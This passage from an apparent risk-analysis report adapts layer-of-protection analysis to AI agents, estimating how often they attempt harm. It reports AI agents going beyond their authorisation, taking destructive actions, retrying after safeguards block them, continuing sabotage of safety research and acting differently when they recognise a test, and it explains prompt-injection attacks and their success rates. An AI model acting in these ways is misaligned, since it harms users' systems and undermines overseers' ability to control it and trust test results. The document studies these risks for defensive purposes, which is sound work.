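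Zhao and colleagues had also saved copies of the sandbox before high-scoring steps, so they could restart the agent from the point of refusal. These partial reruns led them to reject gate 1 and approve gate 2, as the live runs had. With the log already collected, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The saved copies took up 441 gigabytes, though they later calculated that 173 would have been enough.

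The harm rates apply only to the sandbox and its tasks, but the finding about what agents do after a refusal is more general. Treating every refusal as the end of the run underestimated the harm rate by 4.3 percentage points for gate 1 and 6.5 for gate 2. A company that assumes a blocked agent has stopped trying would make the same kind of error.

Zhao and colleagues advise companies to log agents under the most permissive gate that is safe. Companies can replay such a log under stricter rules, but they can learn little from a strict gate's log about how agents would behave under a looser one. This limitation is a problem for LOPA, which needs the frequency of attempts before any safeguard acts, because most companies will have logs only from agents whose safeguards were on.

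Counting sessions with at least one attempt avoids part of the difficulty. Until the first block, the agent behaves as it would without the safeguard, so blocking its first attempt does not change whether the session counts. This reasoning fails if an earlier false alarm has already changed the agent's course, or if the agent knows about the safeguard. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, a stopping gate ended 45% of 400 runs when it was announced in the agent's instructions, 7 percentage points more than when it was not announced. This supports Bouke's warning that a boundary can change how often an agent tries to cross it.

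Replay also fails when the model changes. The original model, given the same inputs and random seeds, reproduced all 99 logged runs, but a new model reproduced none. The old log therefore could not be used to estimate how much harm the new model would do.

For counting attempts, the problems in the published studies suggest a somewhat longer list of fields than replay requires.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
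|---|---|
| A session identifier on every call | Analysts cannot group retries or calculate a rate per session |
| The user's instructions | Reviewers cannot separate a requested deletion from an unrequested one |
| The full command and its target | Searches miss destructive commands with harmless names |
| The monitor's score for every call, including allowed calls | Nobody can work out what another threshold would have blocked |
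| Any harm at each step | Damage before a block looks the same as damage after it |
| The permission mode, and which calls skipped the check | Unchecked calls look like safe ones |
| The versions of the model and system prompt | Analysts mix rates from different agents |
| Whether the run was a test | Deliberate provocations inflate the count |

A list of only the blocked actions provides very little of this. The gate's decisions were the only field that Zhao and colleagues did not need for their replays, because they could recompute them from the monitor's scores.

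## Staged tests of destructive behaviour

In a staged test, researchers create a situation, run the agent in it as often as they like and can leave the safeguards off. Logs contain only situations that arose in use, usually with safeguards on. The test result is a conditional probability, the chance that the agent attempts something destructive once it is in that situation. To get a yearly frequency, an analyst also has to know how often agents face such situations in real work, and whether they behave there as they did in the test.

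### Simulated systems with something to destroy

The most direct design gives the agent an opportunity to damage a system. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a test in which the agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. The agent is under time pressure and can't ask a person for guidance, but it could get past an obstacle by taking a destructive step that nobody authorised. A second model simulates the system by generating plausible output for each of the agent's commands, so deletions do no real damage.

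Anthropic graded a run as destructive if the agent disrupted other users or services, and as ineffective if it gave up without properly checking for a safe way to finish. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's findings, gives combined rates for these two failures of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The card splits the 0.8% into 0.3% destructive and 0.5% ineffective. Only the 0.3% belongs in a LOPA, because giving up too early destroys nothing. Total failures fell about 30-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but destructive actions may have fallen by a different amount.

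OpenAI built a test of this type after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, it could be as high as 3% if there were 100 runs, or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

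In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or causing data loss, in realistic browsing and workplace settings. This comparison helps a buyer choose between the two models, but it can't be the starting point for a LOPA because it doesn't include a rate.

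Newer Claude models have not consistently behaved better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 rates its behaviour slightly behind Mythos Preview's and says that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, describes an improvement on Mythos 5 but a slight regression from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models, which should mean fewer overeager steps. It also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which could mean more harmful attempts of another kind. Analysts therefore have no good reason to apply the 0.3% to a newer model. The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed section by section, includes tests on impossible tasks and on publishing harmful packages to public software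 registries.

Staged tests can also do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 90% interval from about 13% to 33%). Because the agent's task was to break into systems, a company could infer little about agents that fix bugs from even a precise figure.

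### Ambiguous requests

Some tests leave the limits of the request unclear instead of putting an obstacle in the agent's way. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear out old test servers without saying which servers count as old. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 such prompts for AmPermBench, the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The prompts cover four kinds of work with servers and software releases. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which targets the agent may touch, how far the damage could spread or how risky the action is.

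Ji and colleagues ran the prompts through Claude Code's auto mode and judged 253 actions that altered something against a reference answer on what the user had authorised. Their headline result is that auto mode, the safeguard, let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded authorisation. A LOPA starts from the number of all actions that exceeded authorisation, which can be calculated from the published rates.

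Auto mode's classifier checked 160 of the 253 actions. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The only split of the 160 that fits both percentages is 91 unauthorised actions, of which it missed 64, and 69 authorised ones, of which it blocked 22. The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode does not check. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that every unsafe edit therefore counts as a miss. The overall miss rate was 81%, so the number of unsafe edits, *x*, satisfies (64 + *x*) / (91 + *x*) = 0.81, which gives 51.

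| | Checked by the classifier | Unchecked file edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing actions | 160 | 93 | 253 |
| Exceeded authorisation | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Exceeded authorisation and went through | 64 | 51 | 115 |

142 of 253 state-changing actions, or 56%, exceeded what the user had authorised. Multiplying an agent's yearly actions by 56% would overestimate how often it attempts harmful actions, because every prompt in the benchmark is ambiguous by design, while most real requests either have clear limits or involve nothing that the agent could damage. The 253 actions also exclude those that only read something. And an action that exceeds its authorisation without doing damage, such as restarting a server that nobody was using, isn't an attempt in the LOPA sense.

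The action counts also need converting into the share of runs with an attempt. If each prompt ran once, there were about two state-changing actions per prompt and 1.1 unauthorised ones. Several unauthorised actions in one run may serve the same goal, in which case they should count as one event. The share of runs with an attempt could therefore be well below what you would expect from an average of 1.1 per prompt.

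More than a third of the unauthorised actions were file edits, which a search of the logs for dangerous commands would not find. The test environment may account for some of these edits. Ji and colleagues observed that when an agent's expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent got the same effect by editing the files that store the system's state. A company whose agents have the proper tools would probably see fewer of these edits and more shell commands.

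The benchmark also shows that an attempt rate and a safeguard's failure rate can depend on the same feature of the work. Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, and Ji and colleagues attribute the benchmark's higher miss rate of 81% to its different workload. Suppose ambiguous requests lead to 20 attempts a year at a company. About three would get through at the 17% miss rate, and about 16 at the 81% rate. An analyst who combined the number of attempts from ambiguous work with the miss rate from ordinary work would understate the losses by a factor of about five.

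### Replaying real transcripts

Because invented scenarios may not resemble real work, a third design starts from transcripts of real sessions, cuts them off at a chosen point and has a model continue. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing jobs or forcing changes through the version-control system. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each generate the next action, and had another model judge whether each new action was destructive.

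The rates were far higher than in the simulated scenario. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports rates of 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, depending on which model's sessions supplied the transcripts. Mythos Preview's rate was at least 60 times the 0.3% from the simulated scenario.

The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic chose the replayed moments for having ended badly. Call the chance of a destructive action at a given moment *p*. A moment with a high *p* is more likely to end in a destructive action, and so more likely to enter the test. If the same model produces the transcripts and replays them, the expected result is

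replay rate = average of *p*² / average of *p*

where both averages run over all moments in real use. This ratio can never be lower than the average of *p*, and it can be much higher. Suppose an agent passes through a million ordinary moments and 1,000 hard ones.

| | Hard moments | Ordinary moments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Chance of a destructive action | 50% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
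| Destructive transcripts collected | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Destructive again when replayed | 250 | about 0 | 250 |

The replay rate is 250 in 600, or 42%, about 700 times the average rate of 0.06%. The example also shows why a model often doesn't repeat its own destructive action. Anthropic notes that the measured rates stayed below 50% even though every original session led to a destructive act, and takes this as a sign that such acts are abnormal.

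A replay rate therefore can't be used as an attempt rate, but replays can help estimate how the attempt rate changes when a company switches models. Suppose agents made 20 attempts last year. When replayed from those 20 points, the old model repeats the action 45% of the time, and its replacement does something destructive 20% of the time. Multiplying last year's 20 attempts by the ratio of the two replay rates, 20/45, gives about nine attempts a year for the new model.

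That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The new model might never have reached the situation where the transcript begins, in which case nine is too high. It might also fail at moments that the old model handled well, and replaying the old model's failures would not reveal those. Anthropic guarded against the second problem by drawing transcripts from both models' sessions, and found that the gap between the models depended heavily on which model's sessions it used. Generating only one action also misses cases where an agent first checks something and then deletes the files anyway.

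Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in both tests, but total failures fell tenfold in the simulated scenario, while destructive actions fell by roughly half in the replays. A company that upgraded and lowered its estimate of how often destructive actions occur tenfold, based on the scenario, could underestimate their frequency by a factor of about five.

Another test in the same card ranks the models the other way round. External testers gave the models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to compromise AI safety research in small ways. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Without such a beginning, the testers saw no case of Mythos Preview compromising research. They caution that the continuation rate is not a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment, because a model would first have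 to start the sabotage itself. In LOPA terms, the 7% has to be multiplied by the frequency of such starts. The tests without a supplied beginning give only an upper limit on that frequency.

### Prompt injection, counted per attack

The tests so far concern actions that the agent arrives at on its own. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may act on it as though the user had asked. Test results for injection usually take the form of a success rate per attack, so a yearly frequency requires a separate estimate of how many attacks arrive:

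attempts per year = attacks that agents read per year × chance that the agent follows one

Digital Applied (2026) quotes results from the Claude Fable 5 card, in which coding agents running Fable 5 followed 0.41% of attacks and those running the older Opus 4.8 followed 2.09%. The attacker adapted to the model and made 200 tries at each scenario.

| Attacks read in a year | Attempts at 0.41% | Attempts at 2.09% |
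|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 410 | 2,090 |

The choice of model changes the result fivefold, but the number of attacks could vary by a factor of thousands between a company whose agents read only its own code and one whose agents read customers' email. That number can also jump overnight because, as Anthropic notes in the Mythos 5.1 card, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim and compromise every agent that falls for it. Attempts of this kind arrive in clusters, so an average over a quiet year is little help in predicting the next campaign.

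A low success rate per attack offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attack had an independent 0.41% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. But the successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, where a persistent attacker would almost always succeed, while the other scenarios would resist repeated attacks. The rate also reflects a skilled attacker. Many real attacks are probably cruder, so multiplying a count of all attacks by 0.41% would tend to overstate how often they succeed.

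Anthropic has also published a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode (Willison, 2026). Testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with an average of ten attempts per scenario. The upper limit would be 0.4% per attack if all the attempts were independent, but about 4% if repeating a scenario on the same model always gives the same result, because only the 72 scenarios would then count. Willison, who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, wants more independent confirmation and suggests testing instructions planted in a malicious third-party package.

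Those 720 attempts had to get past both the model and auto mode, a separate protection layer, so the zero result reflects both. Anthropic also ran the injection tests on Fable 5.1 with its fallback switched on, which means the older Opus 4.8 can answer in its place when a safety classifier intervenes. The resulting rate therefore describes the two models and the classifier together, and applies only to customers with the same setup.

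### When the model recognises the test

Even a realistic scenario gives the wrong rate if the agent can tell it is a test and acts differently as a result. To check for this, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity for each transcript from an automated behavioural audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

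The objection from cheema is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. For a rough bound, suppose a test finds destructive actions in 0.3% of runs, and the agent recognises the test in 43% of runs and always behaves well when it does. All the destructive actions then come from the other 57%, where the rate is 0.3 / 0.57, or about 0.5%, so correcting for recognition would less than double the estimate. If the agent recognised 95% of the runs, however, the rate in the remainder would be 6%, twenty times the measured one. The 43% comes from a varied audit, and the share could be much higher in a scenario with an unlikely combination of time pressure, absent colleagues and tempting delete commands.

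A model can also be aware of a test without mentioning it. The external testers of Mythos Preview asked models to tell real deployment transcripts from imitations that used the same tasks. Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%. But in tests that didn't include this question, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only 12% of runs, and Opus 4.6 never did. Searching the transcripts for remarks about testing would therefore have found no sign of awareness in Opus 4.6. For this reason, the testers advise caution about their finding that Mythos Preview never compromised research unprompted.

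The bias could also run the other way, because an agent that thinks nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. A test might then produce more destructive actions than real work would. This is plausible because Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems during the misconfigured cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated. An analyst who knows only that a model often recognises tests can widen the interval around the rate measured in a test, but has no basis for moving the estimate up or down.

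### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

Test designers look for scenarios in which models fail, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. This makes test rates higher than the rates in ordinary work. Development then lowers test rates, because once a company has built a test around a known incident, its engineers can train against the weakness it revealed. The next model may pass the test but still fail in situations that nobody has staged. Judging by the test alone, OpenAI's drop from 48% to 0% could reflect a general improvement in respecting limits or a narrower one, although the workplace results suggest that at least some of the improvement is general.

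One way around both pressures is to sample real traffic at random. OpenAI has published evaluations built from production traffic since December 2025, including the simulation of ChatGPT conversations by Williams and colleagues described earlier. The method is similar to Anthropic's replays, except that the conversations are chosen at random. Random selection estimates the average of *p* directly, while choosing sessions that ended badly gives the inflated ratio. Real conversations also contain fewer of the oddities that could reveal a test.

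Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots. A chat reply requires only the conversation so far, but an agent's next command may act on files and databases, so the tester has to restore them as they were or have a model imitate them. Mismatches between the test and real environments caused most of the large errors even in the chat study, and an agent's environment has many more details to get wrong.

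The other difficulty is that attempts may be rare. If agents make one attempt in 10,000 sessions, replaying 10,000 random sessions will turn up about one. Testers can save effort by replaying a larger share of the sessions that look risky, provided they keep track of the share of each group they replay. Suppose a company has 200,000 logged sessions, and a monitor marks 2,000 of them as risky. The company replays all 2,000, plus a random 2,000 of the rest.

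| | Sessions | Replayed | Attempts found | Estimated attempts in all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Not marked | 198,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 99 |
| Total | 200,000 | 4,000 | 41 | 139 |

Most of the estimate comes from the single attempt found among the unmarked sessions. The 90% interval for attempts in unmarked sessions runs from about 5 to 470, so replaying more of these sessions would improve the estimate more than re-examining those marked risky. A monitor that was better at marking risky sessions would leave fewer attempts in the unmarked ones, which would make the total more certain.

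### From a test rate to a yearly frequency

A company without the means to replay its own traffic can still use published test rates if it weights each one by how often the tested situation occurs:

attempts per year = sum over situations of (sessions per year × share of sessions with the situation × attempt rate in that situation)

This is the task-mix formula with situations in place of task types. Take the simulated scenario in which 0.3% of runs were destructive. The company's reviewers read 1,000 random sessions from its logs and find five in which the agent was stuck, had nobody to ask and could have got past the obstacle by destroying something. That suggests the situation arises in 0.5% of sessions, or 1,000 of the 200,000 sessions a year. At a rate of 0.3%, that would be three attempts a year. Applying 0.3% to all 200,000 sessions would have given 600.

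The count of five has a 90% interval from about 2 to 10.5, and that uncertainty alone puts the estimate between 1.2 and 6.3 attempts a year. A less visible error occurs if the reviewers use a looser definition than the test. Agents get stuck all the time, mostly with no tempting way to do damage. If the reviewers marked every session in which an agent hit an obstacle, they might find 100 in 1,000 instead of five, and the estimate would rise to 60 attempts a year without any change in the risk.

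A fuller calculation needs a row for each situation and one for everything else. The shares here and the rates in the second and last rows are invented.

| Situation | Sessions per year | Share with an attempt | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck, with a destructive way out | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Ambiguous request about live servers | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Planted instructions in material the agent reads | 200 | 0.41% | 0.8 |
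| Everything else | 198,760 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Total | 200,000 | | about 26 |

The rarest situation contributes most of the attempts, so the result depends mainly on whether such requests occur 40 times a year or 400. No staged test covers the last row. Leaving it out would mean assuming that agents never attempt anything harmful outside the situations researchers thought of, and the July 2026 deletion through a database comparison command is evidence against that. A real calculation would also need every rate to come from the same model, but here the 0.3% comes from Mythos Preview and the 0.41% from Fable 5.

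The situations also have to match the rest of the LOPA. The second row covers only requests about live servers, so the chance that live credentials are within reach should not be counted again as an enabling condition.

A company with good logs can check the total against what its agents did. If the calculation gives 26 attempts for last year's model, but log reviewers estimate 13 after correcting for missed cases, the tests overstated the frequency by a factor of two. If the same tests then predict ten attempts a year for a new model, five is a reasonable first estimate. This correction applies to the new model only if both models respond to tests in the same way. One reason to doubt that they do is that the share of tests recognised as tests rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

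## Borrowed rates and expert judgement

A company about to run its first agents has no logs in which to count harmful attempts, and published tests may not cover the situations its agents will meet. A new chemical plant similarly has no record of how often its own pumps fail or its operators make mistakes. Its analysts borrow rates from other plants, derive them from general figures for human error, or ask people with experience.

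### Generic tables

Most borrowed values come from tables of typical rates. CCPS keeps one in a database open only to staff of its member companies. *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (CEMHD5, 2017) is a public one, published by the division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that advises on building near hazardous sites. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to an international standard on shutdown systems. The annex includes typical values and a worked example.

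| Event | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A steam control loop fails | 0.1 per year | Typical value in the draft annex |
| A large fuel tank fails catastrophically | 0.000005 per tank per year | Historical records |
| A hose breaks completely while a road tanker is unloading | 0.2 to 40 per million transfers | Fault trees |

Analysts usually round LOPA values to a power of ten. The plant in the annex's example had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, or 0.067 times a year, and the team rounded this up to 0.1. The rounding matters little, because one event in 15 years is consistent with any rate from about 0.003 to 0.3 a year. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) rounds its averages for the US nuclear industry more finely, in steps such as 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times a power of ten.

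The hose rates vary 200-fold because they depend on the safeguards at the site. The highest rate applies to sites with little more than wheel chocks and leak tests. The lowest applies to sites that also have a second device to stop the tanker driving off and a system that cuts the flow if it does. An analyst who uses the lowest rate can't also count the cut-off system as a protection layer, because the rate already reflects it. Similarly, an analyst who borrows a rate from agents whose permission checks were on can't count those checks again.

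HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* describes a British-Dutch project that looked at whether the old failure rates could be updated. It sets out the two parts of any such rate, which are the accidents and the population of equipment in which they happened. Public collections of agent incidents don't include the population in which the incidents happened.

### What goes wrong with borrowed values

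Bridges and colleagues call it a major problem that analysts pick rates from a list without checking that their own plant achieves them or maintains its equipment well enough to. For example, a relief valve in clean gas is much more reliable than one in acid. Some plant staff make the opposite mistake of claiming a lower rate than the table gives, based on perhaps 20 years of records. Bridges and colleagues accept a lower rate only with a written statistical case. They also complain that companies look after their protection layers but neglect initiating events, which calibration, training and checklists can make less frequent.

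Tables can also give very different rates for the same part. *Essence of accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data in risk assessment* (Nair, 2018) compares five published failure rates for a gasket, the seal between two lengths of pipe. The highest, 0.026 a year, is 5,200 times the lowest, 0.000005. Some of that spread may come from different definitions of failure. The lowest rate matches CEMHD5's figure for the loss of one segment of a gasket, which was worked out for pipes carrying chlorine.

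The choice of failure rates can decide whether a site meets a risk limit. Nair estimated the risk from one offshore installation twice. Most of the results were within the limit when the estimate used records of offshore leaks, but HSE's rates for sites on land put the installation over the limit for accidents killing up to five people.

HSE's laboratory found similar weaknesses in practice after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined studies that fuel storage companies had submitted. Most of the studies used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption, and it did so for just one variable.

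Some of the studies split an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were independent. This underestimates the event's frequency if the errors share a cause, such as a faulty gauge. An agent's errors can also share a cause. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, it may choose the wrong command, check the wrong thing and then report that nothing is wrong.

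### Human error as a precedent

A control loop doesn't misread instructions or take shortcuts, but people do, and engineers have been putting numbers on human error for decades. According to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, an American study of reactor safety attempted it in 1975, and the field grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The basic calculation in human reliability analysis is

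errors per year = probability of an error per task × tasks per year

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from 1983, estimates the probability of human error in steps. The analyst breaks the task into elements, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for the working conditions, allows for links between the elements and combines the results. A simpler method, SPAR-H, has only two starting values, which CEMHD5 gives as 0.001 for an action, such as starting a pump, and 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out why the pump stopped. The analyst multiplies the starting value by factors for stress, available time, procedures and other conditions.

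Suppose an operator sets the valves for a transfer 200 times a year. SPAR-H doubles the error rate for high stress, multiplies it by five for a poor procedure and by ten if there is barely enough time. When three or more conditions are adverse, simple multiplication could give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses

*p* = *bm* / (*b*(*m* − 1) + 1)

where *b* is the starting value and *m* is the product of the multipliers.

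| Assumption | Probability per transfer | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| High stress and a poor procedure | 0.01 | 2 |
| The same, with barely enough time | 0.09 | 18 |
| Cautious default without detailed analysis | 0.1 | 20 |

In a LOPA, CEMHD5 generally accepts the default in the last row, and a company has to justify any lower value. The size of the adjustments differs between methods. In the annex that Frederickson reproduces, a trained person fails 1 time in 100 when calm and at least 1 time in 2 under stress. That is a multiplier of at least 50, where SPAR-H would use 2.

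The cautious default of 0.1 works for rare tasks. If operators fill a vessel by hand twice a year, it gives one error in five years, and a plant can design for that. At the same rate, a company with 200,000 agent sessions a year would expect 20,000 attempts, an estimate too high to help it choose safeguards. Even the rate for an action in good conditions, 0.001, gives 200 attempts a year when applied to each session.

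Most of these probabilities also measure how often a person gets a set task wrong, which is different from how often an agent attempts harm, and many such errors cause no damage. CEMHD5 notes that critics fault THERP and similar methods for neglecting errors of commission, in which someone does something they should not have done. A harmful attempt by an agent is always an error of commission. Newer methods such as ATHEANA are meant to include these errors but still lack empirical validation.

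### Which adjustments carry over to agents

The idea of adjusting a rate for working conditions is more useful than the rates themselves. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* lists the 20 conditions affecting human performance in IDHEAS, a later method from the US nuclear regulator. Some of them don't apply to software, while others resemble causes of the incidents and test failures described earlier.

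| Condition for people | Does it carry over to an agent? |
|---|---|
| Heat, noise, physical effort | No |
| Mental fatigue | Not as such. Long sessions may be riskier for other reasons, which rates by session length would show |
| Stress and time pressure | Possibly, through urgent wording. Anthropic's test of reckless actions included time pressure, but alongside other difficulties |
| Poor instructions | Yes. In the test with ambiguous requests, over half of the actions that changed something exceeded the user's authorisation |
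| Poor tools | Yes. Agents without the expected command-line tool edited the system's state files instead |
| Complex tasks | Probably. Agents coordinated out of scope far more often on tasks they never solved |
| Unfamiliar situations | Probably. The July 2026 deletion involved an unusual side effect of a database command |

Even when a condition affects both people and AI agents, the multiplier for people can't be assumed to apply to agents. SPAR-H uses a multiplier of five for people given badly written instructions, but that is no reason to assume such instructions make an agent five times as likely to err. A company can measure the multiplier for an agent by giving it the same tasks with clear and with vague instructions. If the agent attempts a harmful action in 4 in 1,000 runs with clear instructions and 20 in 1,000 with vague ones, the multiplier is about five for that agent on those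 tasks.

The largest difference is that copies of one model share their weaknesses. Suppose 500 projects have the same misleading folder name, which would trick 1 person in 100 into deleting the wrong files. If a different person works on each project, the company should expect about five deletions. Now suppose the company uses one model for all 500, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the name tricks that model every time. The expected number is still five, but the company will get either none or 500. Models' outputs are partly random, so a real case would fall somewhere between these two extremes.

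A rate for human operators averages over careful and careless people, and a large workforce will be close to that average. A company that uses one AI model lacks this variety because all its agents have much the same tendencies, so its rate could be far from the average for all models.

Shared weaknesses also matter when a second copy of a model checks the first copy's work. THERP has a formula for a second person whose errors are linked to the first's. Suppose the second person would fail 1 time in 100 when working alone. Under high dependence, once the first person has failed, the second person's chance of failing rises to (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 1 in 2. Bridges and colleagues are stricter and don't let an analyst use the same work group twice in one scenario. By either rule, an analyst would give the second copy little credit as a check unless tests showed that it catches the first copy's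 mistakes.

### Attackers

Human reliability analysis deals with people who are trying to do their jobs, whereas attackers cause harm on purpose. Analysts disagree about whether an attack can have a frequency.

*Cyber LOPA* treats a cyberattack that makes a control system fail as one more initiating event, alongside a broken part. The method gives each cause its own row, with an expected number of events per year estimated from field data. This lets a plant add the two results and compare the total with a single limit.

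The main objection is that the attacker reacts to the plant. An attacker may choose a plant because a failure there would be expensive, or move to another one after seeing strong defences, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because its failure would be expensive. The attacker may also target the safeguards. In 2017, attackers planted malware in the safety shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Because disabling that system was part of the attack, it would have made no sense to multiply an attack frequency by the system's ordinary failure probability.

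Past counts are also a poor guide. If 1,000 plants ran for a year without a successful attack, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 successful attacks per 1,000 plants a year. A newly discovered flaw in a widely used controller could make that limit invalid within a week.

Analysts who reject estimates of attack frequency often assume that an attack happens and ask what it could achieve. They look for hazard scenarios at the plant in which an attacker could reach the cause and every safeguard over the network, then add a safeguard that can't be reached that way, such as a mechanical relief valve. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 instead has four security levels, defined by the skill and resources of the attacker that a system should withstand. An operator can choose a level without estimating how often such attackers will try.

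For agents, the better approach depends on the attack. Planted instructions sent in bulk arrive often enough to count, so a company can multiply their number by a success rate from staged tests. It can't do this for an attacker who studies its agents and writes one message for them. In that case, it makes more sense to set the attack's probability to 1 and check whether an agent that followed the message could destroy anything important. The result is a loss per attack, not per year, so the company should not add it to the frequency of accidental attempts.

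### Asking experts

Where no table fits, an analyst can ask experts to estimate the probability directly. CEMHD5 calls this absolute probability judgement. It warns that bias and conflict among the experts can undermine the method, and that people often compare it to guessing.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose three engineers estimate that a company's agents will make 1, 10 and 1,000 attempts a year. The ordinary average is 337. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 22. CEMHD5 recommends the geometric mean for combining a single expert's estimates, and here it fairly represents the middle of the group. But LOPA requires the expected number of attempts, which is 337 if each engineer is equally likely to be right.

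Paired comparison is less demanding for experts, who see two possible errors at a time and say only which is more likely. The analyst uses these choices to place the errors on a scale, then converts their positions to probabilities logarithmically, using at least two errors with known rates. Suppose a company has measured 1 harmful attempt per 100,000 code-editing sessions and 1 per 500 data-moving sessions, and its experts' choices place a new kind of task halfway between them. The estimate for that task is about 1 in 7,000. The method is easy to use, but CEMHD5 finds no good evidence that its predictions are accurate.

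The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts. Each expert answers the questions the analyst is studying, along with "seed" questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For every question, the expert gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

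| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Expert C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.00001 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Expert C's ranges are far too narrow, since 11 of the 20 answers fall outside them. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Expert C would therefore get almost no weight, regardless of seniority or confidence.

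Seed questions for agents, such as how many of 10,000 commands a classifier blocked or how many of 500 replayed sessions ended in a deletion, could come from logs the experts haven't seen. But these questions have to be about events common enough to count. An expert who predicts blocked commands well may have no special insight into something that happens once in a million sessions.

### An agent framework built on assigned values

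Some risk models for AI already rely on experts' estimates. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* combines layer of protection analysis (LOPA) with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by probabilities that usually come from expert knowledge. It also describes a variant that replaces each probability with a range when the data are uncertain.

In their July 2026 framework for agents, Karim and colleagues calculate one term, the effectiveness of the controls, in more detail. They model an agent's failure as movement between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. Effectiveness is the chance of reaching the catastrophic state within a set time without the controls, divided by the chance with them. In their example of a warehouse robot, the controls lower the chance of a collision within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, so their effectiveness is about 1.5.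 For a bank's loan-processing agent, the controls lower the corresponding chance from about 30% to 22%, and their effectiveness is about 1.3.

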